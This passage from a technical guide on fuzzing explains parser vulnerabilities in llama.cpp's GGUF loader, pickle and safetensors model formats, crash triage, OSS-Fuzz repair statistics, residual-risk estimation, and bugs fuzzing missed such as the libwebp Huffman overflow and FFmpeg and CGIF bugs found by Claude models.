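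| Number of dimensions | Accepted more than the four it had room for | CVE-2024-21802 |

The developers fixed all five on the same day, but a similar bug appeared in the code that adds up tensor sizes. Each tensor's size was plausible, but the total could wrap around to a small number. llama.cpp then allocated too little memory for the weights. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes the result as an out-of-bounds read or write on the heap. The fix checked for an overflow before each addition, roughly like this:

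```c
if (SIZE_MAX - total < tensor_size)
    return TOO_LARGE;
total += tensor_size;
```

`SIZE_MAX` is the largest value the total can hold, so the check is correct if the program applies it everywhere and `tensor_size` is right, but both assumptions failed in practice.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) reports that the earlier fix did not cover other calculations in the same function. A malicious file could still cause llama.cpp to allocate too small a buffer and write at least 528 bytes past its end. Build b8146 fixed this.

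The other problem was an overflow in `ggml_nbytes()`, the function that calculates a tensor's size from its dimensions and number type (CVE-2026-33298). Crucible gives an example in which a tensor needs exabytes of memory but the function returns only 4 MB. The later check then uses this small value and finds no problem. Build b7824 fixed the multiplication. The build numbers show that this fix came before the one for CVE-2026-27940, although Crucible presents this bug as the last in the series.

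A fuzzing harness for this code has to load the model's vocabulary and use it to convert between text and tokens, not just read the header. Otherwise it would miss bugs such as CVE-2025-49847, a buffer overflow in llama.cpp's vocabulary code. The code converted a length to a smaller integer type, which let the length bypass a check. As with image decoders, the harness can skip running the model.

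The tester can start with a model of one or two small tensors. Random changes to single fields may find missing limits, but an overflow in a total often depends on several dimensions or tensors. Crucible therefore changes GGUF fields in combination and creates files whose counts and sizes don't match. The calculated tensor size and the running total are also good candidates for value coverage.

Crucible presents the repeated incomplete fixes as the strongest argument for continuous structure-aware fuzzing over manual review. But its list does not record how any of the three overflow bugs from 2025 and 2026 were found, so they are not evidence that fuzzing works better than manual review. After the first report, a reviewer could also have searched the parser for every similar size calculation. The two methods work well together here, because a reviewer can find suspicious calculations and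 a fuzzer can test whether the repaired checks work.

### What code review found in llama.cpp

Several of the later findings came from reading code. In May 2026, a researcher posting as 135266653 (2026, *Security Advisory*) reported six issues in GGUF parsers after a code audit. The parser set no upper limit on alignment, the value that determines where the tensor data begins. On a 32-bit system, a huge value could make the program read from the wrong part of the file. The parser also allowed strings of up to 1 GB, which could exhaust memory on small machines.

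The researcher rated the alignment problem critical, but the overflow affects only 32-bit systems, so the rating should not determine the priority for a service on 64-bit servers.

GGUF's C++ parser rejects tensors with more than four dimensions, but the Python reader had no such limit and could try to read about 32 GB. Differential fuzzing could find this bug easily because one parser rejects a file that the other tries to load. It could also reveal other checks that developers added to only one parser.

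*Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) describes ten vulnerabilities that the security company Cyera found in llama.cpp. The researchers looked for places where other code passes control or data to llama.cpp's C++ code. They reviewed three areas, which were GGUF metadata, the Android interface and the web server. Five of the ten bugs still had no official fix in the code they checked on June 1, 2026, so Cyera published its own patches.

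Two of the bugs were use-after-free errors in the web server. To save memory, the server can be set to unload the model after a period without requests. A request that arrived just before the unloading could keep using the vocabulary after the server had freed it. The researchers found the problem by writing out the steps of two threads side by side and looking for a point where one could free memory the other still needed, then confirmed it with AddressSanitizer.

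An ordinary GGUF harness would not find this bug, because it loads one file at a time in a single thread. To find it, a harness would have to send requests while another thread unloads the model, and might still need many attempts to get the timing right. Tokarev and Itach advise leaving the setting off until the server is fixed if untrusted users can send requests.

Fuzzing is better suited to another bug on Cyera's list, CVE-2026-43629, an overflow in the code that restores llama.cpp's saved working memory for a conversation. Tokarev and Itach warn against loading this saved state from untrusted sources. A service that lets users upload saved-state files should have a separate fuzzing harness for the parser that reads them.

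Cyera also found CVE-2026-7482 in Ollama. Tokarev and Itach call it a critical memory leak that attackers can trigger without logging in, and place it in the same layer of manually managed memory as the llama.cpp bugs.

The known discovery methods give a mixed picture:

| Finding | How researchers found it |
|---|---|
| CVE-2016-1541 in libarchive | AFL, while testing Malheur |
| Out-of-bounds read in HDF5 through h5py | Fuzzing with Atheris |
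| Five GGUF bugs from January 2024 | Crucible gives no method |
| Three GGUF overflow bugs from 2025 and 2026 | Crucible gives no method |
| Six issues reported in May 2026 | Code audit |
| Cyera's ten llama.cpp bugs | Code audit, with tests to confirm the server bugs |

### Why pickle is different

A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects. These instructions can import a function and call it with arguments from the file. This is useful for complicated objects, but it also means a file can make Python run a command. PyTorch models traditionally use pickle, so opening a model from an untrusted source can be as risky as running a program from that source.

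A malicious pickle file can run commands without exploiting a parser bug, because the file can be valid and Python executes its instructions as designed. An ordinary fuzzer therefore reports nothing if the command runs and the loader returns normally. Python's documentation includes a warning to load pickle data only from trusted sources.

Fuzzing can find memory errors in the C code that reads pickle files, but an attacker who can supply the file doesn't need one, because the format already lets a file run code. A mutated file may call a function that deletes files or starts another program, so testers should run a pickle harness in a container.

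PyTorch's restricted mode, `weights_only=True`, is meant to load model weights without running arbitrary code. A fuzzer can test this rule with a harness that crashes when the loader calls a function the mode does not allow. CVE-2025-32434 allowed such calls in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. In normal pickle loading, the same check would mostly report intended behaviour.

Differential fuzzing can also help people who scan pickle files before loading them. If the scanner and the loader interpret a file differently, the scanner may approve the file without checking some of the instructions that the loader runs. PickleFuzzer can reveal such differences by comparing implementations.

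Other model formats can contain code. GGUF metadata may include a chat template, which is text that arranges the user's messages in the form the model expects. A bug in how the Python package llama-cpp-python processed these templates let a malicious one run commands (CVE-2024-34359). Crucible estimates that the bug potentially affected more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. A harness that only parses the GGUF file would miss this bug, because the template runs later.

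### How safetensors reduces the risk

Hugging Face developed safetensors as a safer way to store model weights. Unlike pickle, the format has no instructions for calling functions. A file begins with the length of its header, followed by a JSON description of each tensor's name, data type, shape and position, and then the raw numbers.

| Format | What loading involves | Main risk | Useful oracle |
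|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Following instructions to rebuild objects | The file can run code by design | Calls that a restricted mode should block |
| GGUF, in llama.cpp | Parsing metadata and weights in C++ | Memory errors | AddressSanitizer and a memory limit |
| safetensors, in the official library | Parsing a JSON header in Rust | Missing checks or excessive memory use | Consistency checks and a second parser |

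The official parser is written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors unless the programmer uses its unsafe features. It still has to check that each tensor's shape matches the amount of data and that tensors do not overlap. It also limits the size of the header, so a small file cannot make it allocate memory for an enormous JSON description.

Trail of Bits audited safetensors for Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI in 2023 and found no critical flaw that allowed a file to run code. The auditors did find missing checks that allowed polyglot files, which one program might read as a safetensors model and another as a different format. Hugging Face added the checks.

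The safetensors audit does not cover every program that reads the format. Because the format is simple, developers can write their own C++ parsers and can make the same mistakes in handling sizes as in GGUF. They can fuzz these parsers with AddressSanitizer and compare the results with those of the official library, including which files each one rejects.

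## Sorting crashes, getting them fixed and deciding when to stop

A fuzzing campaign produces a folder of files that made the harness crash, run too long or use too much memory. These files usually far outnumber the bugs. In the PyTorch campaign described earlier, two bugs accounted for 345 crashing inputs. Before reporting anything, the tester has to find out how many bugs there are, which ones matter, and which crashes come from mistakes in the harness.

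### From a crash file to a regression test

The usual procedure has seven steps:

1. Run the file again by itself on the same build. If it crashes only sometimes, the cause may be an earlier input, the timing of threads, or the amount of free memory.
2. Shrink the file with a tool such as `afl-tmin`, which removes and simplifies bytes as long as the program still crashes. It is much easier to find the faulty field in a 40-byte file than in a photograph.
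3. Group crashes that seem to have the same cause, usually by stack trace. This is a list of the function that crashed, the function that called it, and so on.
4. Rate how much damage each bug could do.
5. Check that the program people actually use can reach the bug.
6. Report the bug privately to the maintainers, with the small file, the sanitizer's report, the exact version and the build options.
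7. Once there is a fix, add the file to the project's tests and to the seed corpus.

Shrinking a crashing file can replace one bug with another, because `afl-tmin` normally accepts any crash. The tester should compare the stack traces before and after, and keep the original file.

In the fifth step, the tester compiles the shipped program with its normal settings plus AddressSanitizer, then supplies the file the way a user would. This identifies crashes that occur only because a checksum was disabled or the harness misused an internal function.

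OSS-Fuzz automates much of this work with ClusterFuzz, which removes duplicate crashes, shrinks the input that triggers each one and searches for the change that introduced the bug. Each test in the search halves the range of suspect changes, so ten tests are enough for 1,024 changes.

The tester should save the build along with the crash file, because the right compiler or library version may be hard to find a few years later. *ARVO* (2026) explains that the public database of OSS-Fuzz vulnerabilities relies on reproducing each bug soon after the report, and that nobody keeps the bugs reproducible over time.

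### One bug or several?

Suppose an image decoder has three mistakes. The function `alloc_image` calculates the picture size in 32 bits and sometimes allocates too little memory. The functions that read the palette and the colour profile both pass an unchecked length to a shared copying function. The fuzzer saves five files:

| File | Function that crashed | Its caller | The caller's caller | Actual mistake |
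|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `fill_grey` | `decode_pixels` | `decode_image` | Size calculation |
| 2 | `fill_palette` | `decode_pixels` | `decode_image` | Size calculation |
| 3 | `fill_rgb` | `decode_pixels` | `decode_image` | Size calculation |
| 4 | `copy_bytes` | `read_data` | `read_palette` | Palette length |
| 5 | `copy_bytes` | `read_data` | `read_profile` | Profile length |

Comparing the top two functions produces four groups, three for the size bug and one for the two length bugs together. Comparing three functions separates files 4 and 5 but still splits the size bug. No number of functions gives the right answer here, because `alloc_image` has already returned when the program crashes, so it isn't in the stack trace. AddressSanitizer's report helps because it also shows where the program allocated the memory.

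AFL's count of "unique" crashes can be even higher. AFL treats a crash as new if the run took an edge that no earlier crash had taken, or missed an edge that every earlier crash had taken. Adding a harmless text comment to file 1 might therefore add another "unique" crash to the count.

Merging two bugs into one report is worse than splitting one bug across two, because a developer may fix the palette length and close the report without fixing the profile bug. The tester should therefore rerun every file in the group after a fix; in this case, file 5 would still crash. But a file that stops crashing may contain a second problem that the program no longer reaches, so fuzzing again from the old crash files is worthwhile.

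The number of bugs also depends on how developers fix them. If they make `copy_bytes` check the size of its destination, one change repairs both length bugs. This makes bug counts a poor way to compare campaigns.

### Rating severity

*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) examined 23,907 bugs that OSS-Fuzz reported in 316 projects between 2016 and 2020, and grouped the most common types by their likely effect.

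| Main effect | Types of bug | Share of all bugs |
|---|---|---|
| The program stops or slows down | Timeouts, memory exhaustion, null pointers, stack overflows, memory leaks, aborts | 52% |
| The program's logic goes wrong | Integer overflows, failed assertions, invalid shifts, division by zero | 23% |
| Data may leak | Reads past a buffer, reads of uninitialised or freed memory | 14% |
| An attacker may change memory | Writes past a buffer | 2% |

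The type of bug is only a starting point for rating its severity, and the tester also has to read the code that follows the error. An integer overflow may be harmless, or it may determine the size of a buffer. AddressSanitizer normally stops at the first error, so a bug it reports as a bad read may also cause a bad write a few lines later.

Severity also depends on who can supply the file. In the captioning service from earlier, any user could trigger a bad write in the JPEG decoder, but only the company could trigger one in the model loader. A library's maintainers and its users may therefore reasonably rate the same bug differently.

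### What happens to the reports

OSS-Fuzz found half of the bugs in Ding and Le Goues's study within five days of the change that introduced them. Developers fixed most of the bugs, with a median repair time of 5.3 days. 90% of the fixes came within 90 days, OSS-Fuzz's normal deadline for making a report public. These figures cover only bugs that fuzzing found, so they exclude those it missed, such as the slice-height bug in FFmpeg's MagicYUV decoder.

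At the time of the study, 22% of the bugs had no confirmed fix, and half of these had been open for more than 437 days. Bugs that the developers could not reliably reproduce made up 13% of the total, and 86% of them remained unfixed, compared with 12% of the others. Timeouts were especially hard to reproduce reliably, probably because they depend on how busy the machine is.

Developers repaired memory leaks in a median of 2.3 days, buffer overflow writes in 2.8 and timeouts in 10. Memory leaks are usually less dangerous than overflow writes, so repair speed probably depends on how easy a bug is to fix as well as how dangerous it is.

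Some bugs also block further fuzzing. If almost every mutant crashes at the same place, the fuzzer rarely reaches the code beyond it. ClusterFuzz identified 11% of the bugs it checked for this problem as fuzz blockers. Developers took a median of 12 days to fix them, compared with 4 days for other bugs. Until a fix arrives, a tester can patch the fuzzing build locally, or turn off leak detection if leaks are the problem.

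Ding and Le Goues found CVE records for only 98 of the bugs. The true number may be higher, because CVE records do not always link to the OSS-Fuzz report. Still, a tool that checks installed packages against the CVE list would miss most of these bugs, just as it would have missed the libheif fix that never reached Discourse.

The totals have since grown, but the repair rate has hardly changed. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) counted 72,660 reports in 1,201 projects and found that 56,173 of the reports (77%) were marked as fixed. The rest include reports that nobody could reproduce and bugs that are still open. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) credits OSS-Fuzz with helping to find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs.

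### The repair bottleneck

AI models can now find bugs faster than people can check and repair them. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities that its Claude models found in 680 open-source projects, and it knew of patches for 629, about 12% (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
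| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after this review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without this review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The first bottleneck is human review, which Anthropic calls the rate-limiting step. It had covered only 17% of the candidates. The second is repair, since maintainers had acknowledged almost six times as many reports as they had patched.

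Some reports were only days old, so the 12% is not a final repair rate. It also isn't comparable with the 77% for OSS-Fuzz, whose projects chose to receive reports and have had years to deal with many of them. Some unpatched reports may not need a patch. The direct reports may contain false positives, and the confirmed findings include duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because normal programs can't reach them. However, "patched" means only that the project has released a fix, which many users may not have installed.

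A tester can help maintainers by sending one report per cause, with a small crash file and a tested patch. This is especially useful after a new harness produces a burst of crashes. Ding and Le Goues found such bursts in many projects and warn that they can overwhelm developers. A company that depends on the library should be prepared to patch its own copy or turn off the affected format while it waits for a fix.

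### Disputes over who should fix a bug

Maintainers sometimes consider a bug somebody else's responsibility. Stevens and colleagues ask whether Malheur's developers should have to worry about bugs in libarchive, and whether OpenCV should give up speed to handle invalid files that an application failed to filter out. Malheur and libarchive both changed their code. Malheur's patch came in March 2016, and libarchive released its fix in May.

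The bugs that only changed a model's answer were harder to get fixed, and maintainers marked many of them "won't fix". Even the memory error that could have let an attacker change Malheur's feature matrix got a patch but no CVE. Stevens and colleagues conclude that people misunderstand the threat. But the maintainers of a general image library may not know that it is used for security cameras, so they may see an incorrectly rendered JPEG as a minor defect. A report is more convincing if it names a real application and explains what the wrong answer would let an attacker do.

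Researchers can disagree even about whether maintainers have confirmed a bug. Stevens and colleagues wrote that OpenCV's maintainers had acknowledged three of their findings, while Xiao and colleagues wrote that the developers had confirmed none. Xiao and colleagues cite a public OpenCV issue that they consulted in September 2017. The maintainers may have acknowledged the reports privately without confirming them in that issue, but neither paper gives enough detail to tell. The two CVEs for OpenCV don't prove that its maintainers confirmed the bugs, because organisations outside a project can also issue CVEs.

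Tokarev and Itach began reporting bugs in llama.cpp through GitHub's advisory system in July 2025. The project closed the first report in January 2026 without a fix. It closed the reports about the Android interface on the day they arrived, three weeks after replacing that code. The researchers reported the web server bugs around April, and the project closed that report without a fix about a month later.

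MITRE, which runs the CVE list, assigned no numbers despite months of requests. The security company VulnCheck assigned ten in May 2026, and half of the bugs were still unpatched at the start of June. This account comes from the researchers and doesn't include the maintainers' reasons. A bug may still be present after its report is closed, but anyone who has the crash file can test their own version.

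### When coverage stops growing

A fuzzer can run forever, so the tester has to decide when more fuzzing is no longer worthwhile. Coverage usually rises quickly at first, then levels off. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simple rule to stop when the fuzzer finds fewer than 10 new branches in 15 minutes.

A rule like this cannot distinguish a fuzzer that has explored everything within reach from one that is stuck behind a checksum or another fuzz blocker. Coverage may also start growing again. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran AFL on the XML library libxml2 for three months and found two distinct phases, with a sudden increase between them. When coverage levels off, the tester should therefore check the coverage report for code that a new seed, dictionary or harness could reach.

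GitHub's researcher bases the target of more than 90% code coverage on experience, not on an experiment. In OSS-Fuzz, the compression library bzip2 reaches 93% and the PDF library Poppler about 60%. GStreamer had only about 19% and two active harnesses after seven years of fuzzing, which helps explain how the researcher still found 29 vulnerabilities in it. Low coverage is a clear warning, but these examples do not show that 90% is enough. Fuzzing can miss a bug even with full coverage, as GitHub's division example showed.

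The right coverage target also depends on which code the percentage counts. Suppose a library has 10,000 lines, of which 6,000 decode images, 3,000 encode them and 1,000 can never run on the tester's system. A decoding harness can reach 60% at most, and adding an encoding harness raises the limit to 90%. If a service only decodes images, 60% would cover all the library code it uses.

Nobody knows the exact limit on reachable coverage. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, explain that analysing the source code can give an upper bound, but that no method can decide in every case whether a piece of code is reachable. Checking coverage of the files and functions that matter is more useful than aiming for one percentage across the whole library.

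### Estimating the chance of a new discovery

Statistics can help estimate how much a fuzzer has yet to find. *STADS* (2018), by Marcel Böhme, applied methods from ecology to fuzzing. An ecologist who keeps finding new species can assume that many more remain. In fuzzing, the "species" are coverage elements such as edges.

The basic formula is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during their wartime work on the Enigma cipher:

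expected new elements in the next run ≈ elements seen in exactly one run ÷ number of runs

To see why this works, suppose that each run has a fixed chance *p* of reaching a given element. The next run discovers the element if it reaches it and the previous *n* runs all missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that exactly one of the *n* runs reached it is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), because it could have been any of them. Dividing this by *n* gives *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), which is almost the chance that the next run discovers the element. Adding these probabilities over all elements gives the formula.

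Suppose a fuzzer has done a billion runs and reached 20 elements exactly once. The estimated chance that the next run reaches a new element is 20 ÷ 1,000,000,000, or 2 in 100 million. On average, the fuzzer would need 50 million more runs to reach one, which takes about 14 hours at 1,000 runs per second.

A new element is usually not a bug. If the campaign has found no bugs, and an undiscovered bug would count as a new element, then the chance that the next run finds a bug (the residual risk) can be no higher than the chance that it finds a new element. An accurate estimate of the chance of finding a new element is therefore an upper limit on the residual risk.

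This limit applies only to attackers who search in a similar way. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the risk as the chance that an attacker with a similar or less efficient fuzzer, and similar or fewer resources, finds a vulnerability the tester missed. The limit doesn't cover an attacker who reads the code and builds a file that triggers the vulnerability.

### Why the estimate can be wrong

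The formula can overestimate the chance of a discovery because runs often cover elements in groups. In an example from Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2025), the 100th run enters a new part of the program and covers about a thousand blocks at once. The number of blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so the estimate becomes 10.21, even though a probability can't exceed 1.

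The new method counts the runs that contain at least one such block. In the example, three of the 100 runs do, so the estimate is 3%. If only two runs had produced the 20 rare elements in the billion-run campaign, the estimate would fall to 2 in a billion, and the average wait would rise from 14 hours to almost six days. On eight real programs, the new method's typical error was one-fifth that of the old formula. A tester using the old formula would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping.

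Coverage feedback causes the opposite problem. The Good-Turing formula assumes that the chance of reaching each element stays the same, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes these chances whenever it keeps a new file. In the "HI!" example, once the fuzzer had saved an input beginning with "HI", it needed to change only one byte to cause the crash. Most earlier runs started from a less advanced corpus, so an estimate based on them understates the current chance of a crash.

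This effect is called adaptive bias. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators that ignore it substantially underestimate the risk. A tester who relies on them may stop a campaign that should have run for many times as long. The paper proposes estimators that correct for the bias.

Since the two errors work in opposite directions, the figure of 2 in 100 million should not go into a security guarantee. A tester can get a cleaner estimate by freezing the corpus and turning off coverage feedback for a separate set of runs. The chances then stay fixed, but the result describes only what the fuzzer would find from those files without feedback.

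A newer proposal is to wait until the number of elements seen once equals the number seen twice. If 1,000 elements were equally likely, this would happen when the fuzzer had seen each one twice on average. About 271 would have appeared once, 271 twice and 135 not at all. The number seen once would then be a safe upper limit for the number still missing, but in real programs some elements are far rarer than others. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) is a plan to test the rule on real and artificial programs and contains no results yet.

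### The exponential cost of new bugs

Adding computers to a fuzzing campaign brings diminishing returns in new bugs. Böhme and Falk studied campaigns on almost 300 programs, totalling more than four years of processor time. They found that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but that each additional bug within a fixed time requires exponentially more machines.

The table uses four invented bugs to show how this can happen. Each bug is ten times harder to find than the one before, and every machine does 1,000 runs per second.

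| Chance of finding the bug in one run | Average time on one machine | Average time on ten machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 in 100 million | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 in 1 billion | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 1 in 10 billion | 116 days | 12 days |

Ten machines find each bug ten times faster than one machine does, but they typically find only one more bug in a 28-hour campaign.

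Böhme and Falk simulated the larger campaigns by dividing the times from recorded campaigns by the number of machines. This assumes that all machines share new files instantly, so real machines would do worse. They also removed the seeds from the OSS-Fuzz projects, because with seeds the fuzzers often stopped making progress almost immediately.

In the paper's hypothetical example, Google finds nothing more with 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million for a month and fixes the five critical bugs it finds. An attacker who then ran the same fuzzer on 5 million machines for a month would still have at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical bug. That estimate doesn't apply to an attacker with a better harness or a different method. Likewise, a tester whose campaign has slowed down should change the harness, seeds or oracle before paying for more machines. The repaired libyaml harness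 described earlier reached far more code without extra machines.

It makes sense to end a campaign on one version of a program, but fuzzing should resume when the code changes. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) cites Zhu and Böhme's finding that about 77% of new OSS-Fuzz bugs came from recent changes. It is practical to fuzz briefly after every change, starting from the saved corpus, and to run a longer campaign before a major release or after adding a new format.

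### Judging someone else's campaign

A supplier may say that its software has been "fuzzed for six months without a crash". These questions help to establish what that means:

1. Which version did the supplier fuzz, and does it match the installed one in its build options and bundled libraries?
2. Which functions and file formats did the harnesses reach? Ask for coverage by source file, not just one percentage.
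3. Did the supplier compile the dependencies with instrumentation and sanitizers?
4. What counted as a failure? A campaign that looked only for crashes would miss most wrong images and files written outside the target folder.
5. What were the limits on file size, image dimensions, memory and time, and how do they compare with the service's limits?
6. How many runs did the fuzzer complete, and when did it last reach new code? A calendar period means little if the build was broken. GitHub reports that this has happened to more than one OSS-Fuzz project.
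7. How did the supplier count bugs? A list of fixes is more informative than a number of unique crashes.
8. Which reports are still open, and did anyone dismiss crashes because they were hard to reproduce?
9. Does fuzzing restart when the code or a dependency changes?
10. Can the campaign find a known bug? Put an old bug back into a test copy, remove its crash file from the seeds and run the fuzzer. If it can't find the bug in a reasonable time, the absence of other crashes is weak evidence.

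## What fuzzing misses and what other methods find

Even a campaign that passes all of those checks can miss bugs, either because the fuzzer never runs the faulty code or because it runs the code millions of times without reaching the state that triggers the error. A new harness or seed usually fixes the first problem but often doesn't help with the second.

### Code the fuzzer never runs

GStreamer is the clearest example, with 29 vulnerabilities and only about 19% coverage. It had two active harnesses in OSS-Fuzz, while OpenSSL had 139. Ubuntu uses GStreamer to make thumbnails whenever someone opens a folder of videos, so a malicious file can reach it without being played. GitHub partly blames false confidence, because developers who enrol a project may assume that Google now protects it. Low coverage is common. SecurityWeek reported that when OSS-Fuzz was six years old, Google put the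 average at about 30% of a project's code.

Poppler looked much better, with 16 harnesses and about 60% coverage, but some of its dependencies were barely covered. Coverage was very low for FreeType, Cairo and libpng, probably because OSS-Fuzz had built them without instrumentation. The build also lacked DjVuLibre, a library that reads an old format for scanned documents and comes with Ubuntu's document viewers by default. GitHub's researcher found a critical vulnerability in DjVuLibre, and a colleague showed that opening one malicious file was enough to compromise the computer.

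Exiv2 reads and writes the metadata in photographs. Fuzzing had found several vulnerabilities in it since 2021, but outside researchers were still reporting new ones in 2025, including CVE-2025-26623 and CVE-2025-54080. GitHub says fuzzing missed these because people usually neglect to fuzz code that writes files. A service that uses Exiv2 to remove location data from uploaded photographs runs this code on untrusted input.

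Fuzzing can also miss bugs when the harness calls a library differently from the way real programs do. Isosceles' *The WebP 0day* describes a heap overflow in FreeType that attackers used against Chrome, although researchers had fuzzed FreeType heavily. The harnesses did not match real use, and Isosceles believes that fuzzing would have found the bug if someone had updated them.

Mutating the input file cannot trigger code that runs only when something outside the file goes wrong, such as a failed memory allocation or an interrupted read. GitHub recommends fault injection, in which the tester makes such operations fail on purpose. For example, the harness could make one in every hundred memory allocations fail and check that the decoder cleans up correctly.

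The fuzzing service can also lose coverage. SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities* points out that OSS-Fuzz stops each job after a few hours, and that a slow program with a large corpus may spend much of that time starting up. OSS-Fuzz then uses libFuzzer to merge the results, but libFuzzer distinguishes inputs less finely than AFL++ does. SRLabs estimates that each merge discards 10–20% of the coverage AFL++ has found.

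### The libwebp bug

In September 2023, Google released an urgent Chrome update for CVE-2023-4863, a heap buffer overflow in libwebp that attackers were already exploiting. Isosceles thinks it was probably the same bug that Citizen Lab, a research group, had just found being used to install spyware on an iPhone. The bug was in the decoder for lossless WebP images, which OSS-Fuzz had covered extensively.

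Lossless WebP uses Huffman coding, which gives common values short binary codes and rare values long ones. The file stores the length of each value's code, and the decoder builds lookup tables from these lengths. If there are five possible values and the decoder looks up two bits first, it needs a first table with four entries, one for each pair of bits, and further tables for any codes longer than two bits.

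| Code lengths of the five values | First table | Second table | Total entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

In the first row, the two long codes differ only in their third bit, so the second table needs two entries. In the second row, the long codes continue for up to two more bits, so the second table needs four. No valid set of lengths for five values needs more than eight entries in total. A programmer could therefore reserve eight, as long as the decoder rejects invalid lengths before writing anything.

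libwebp's developers had made the same calculation for their much larger tables. A picture uses groups of five tables, and in the case SRLabs analysed, these can have at most 654, 630, 630, 630 and 410 entries. The buffer held exactly the total, 2,954. But the decoder filled in each table before checking that the code was valid, so an invalid set of lengths could make the last table too large. The overflow happened if the first four tables had already used up their space. In the fixed version, the decoder first goes through the lengths without writing, and rejects invalid codes at that point.

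Edge coverage barely helped the fuzzers. Decoding any lossless picture runs the code that builds the tables, and building a table with 630 entries covers much the same edges as building one with 600. The fuzzers therefore had no signal to keep the input with the larger table and mutate it further. The residual-risk estimates described earlier would not have revealed the risk either, since they are based on the assumption that an undiscovered bug comes with new coverage.

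The libwebp and Firefox fuzzers could detect the bug, and a file that triggers it can be small, but they had never generated one. When SRLabs tested a known crash file of only 236 bytes, two of libwebp's seven harnesses crashed on it. A developer wrote in Mozilla's *Out-of-bounds write in BuildHuffmanTable* that Firefox's existing fuzzer also detected the bug when given such a file.

The lead developer of AFL++ ran the experiment at SRLabs, which at first reported that fuzzing could find the bug but later retracted this because a partly corrupted file had slipped into the seeds. The corrected experiment ran AFL++ in many configurations at once, including CmpLog, laf-intel and context-sensitive coverage, with only the functions on the path to the bug instrumented. It produced no crash in three days. Even with a seed that already contained two-thirds of the special tables, the fuzzer needed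 about 40 hours to find the bug.

According to SRLabs, the fuzzer would have to guess about 20 specific bytes without feedback. Twenty bytes have about 1.5 × 10^48 possible combinations. Isosceles found that many different inputs trigger the overflow, which improves the odds, but SRLabs still expects a random search to take longer than thousands of years.

After the fix, Google wrote a fuzzer that passes its input straight to the function that reads the Huffman codes, so mutations no longer have to keep the rest of the WebP file valid. Isosceles ran this fuzzer briefly on the vulnerable version and did not find the bug. A short run is weak evidence, but the main difficulty remains because the fuzzer still has to produce four very large valid tables followed by an invalid one.

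A stricter oracle might help more. The fuzzing build could give each table its own block of memory, with exactly the number of entries the developers calculated. AddressSanitizer would then report any table that grew too large, whatever the other four contained. The fuzzer would still need to find an unusual set of code lengths, but for only one table.

### Wrong assumptions in CGIF and FFmpeg

Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the model Claude Opus 4.6 had found a buffer overflow in CGIF, a small GIF library, by reading the code. The library was written on the assumption that compressed data would never be larger than the original, and the buffer overflowed when it was.

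GIF compresses images with a method called LZW. The encoder adds each new sequence of pixels to a dictionary so that it can later replace a repeated sequence with a single code. When the dictionary is full, the encoder writes a "clear" code and starts a new dictionary. In a picture with 256 colours, the dictionary has room for about 3,800 new sequences. If the pixels never repeat a sequence, the encoder writes one code per pixel plus an extra clear code every 3,800 pixels or so, so the output has more codes than the picture has pixels.

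Carlini and colleagues note that a fuzzer could reach every line and branch in CGIF without finding this bug. An ordinary photograph may already fill the dictionary and run the code that clears it. The overflow also requires that the earlier pixels compressed badly, and edge coverage does not record how much space is left in the buffer. A tester who suspected that the output could be larger than the input could make the harness crash whenever that happened, but thinking to check for this is most of the work of finding the bug.

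The FFmpeg bug also involves a limit that normal files never approach. FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, one of the most common video formats, divides each frame into slices and records in a table which slice each block of pixels belongs to. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, explain that the table entries are 16-bit, but the slice counter is 32-bit and has no upper limit. The decoder first sets every entry to 65,535, which means "no slice yet".

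Slices are numbered from zero, so the last slice in a frame of 65,536 gets the number 65,535, which is also the value that marks the area just outside the picture. The decoder therefore treats a nonexistent neighbouring block as part of the same slice and writes outside the buffer. The underlying bug dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Anthropic's researchers do not consider it critical, because an attacker can write only a few bytes and would struggle to exploit that. FFmpeg has fixed it.

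Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) adds that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the bug. They missed it because a real frame has only a handful of slices, so the tests kept running the line with small slice numbers. AFL's hit counts don't guide it towards the bug either, because a loop that runs 65,536 times falls into the same bucket as one that runs 200 times. A file that triggers the bug would also take up about 330 kB even at five bytes per slice, which is more than the 200,000-byte limit in the OpenCV harness shown earlier.

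### Inputs that are too large or too slow

Some bugs appear only with very large files. CVE-2022-40303, an integer overflow in the XML library libxml2, requires an input of more than 2 GB, but according to GitHub, AFL limits inputs to 1 MB. Raising the limit would not help much, because fuzzing is inefficient on large files.

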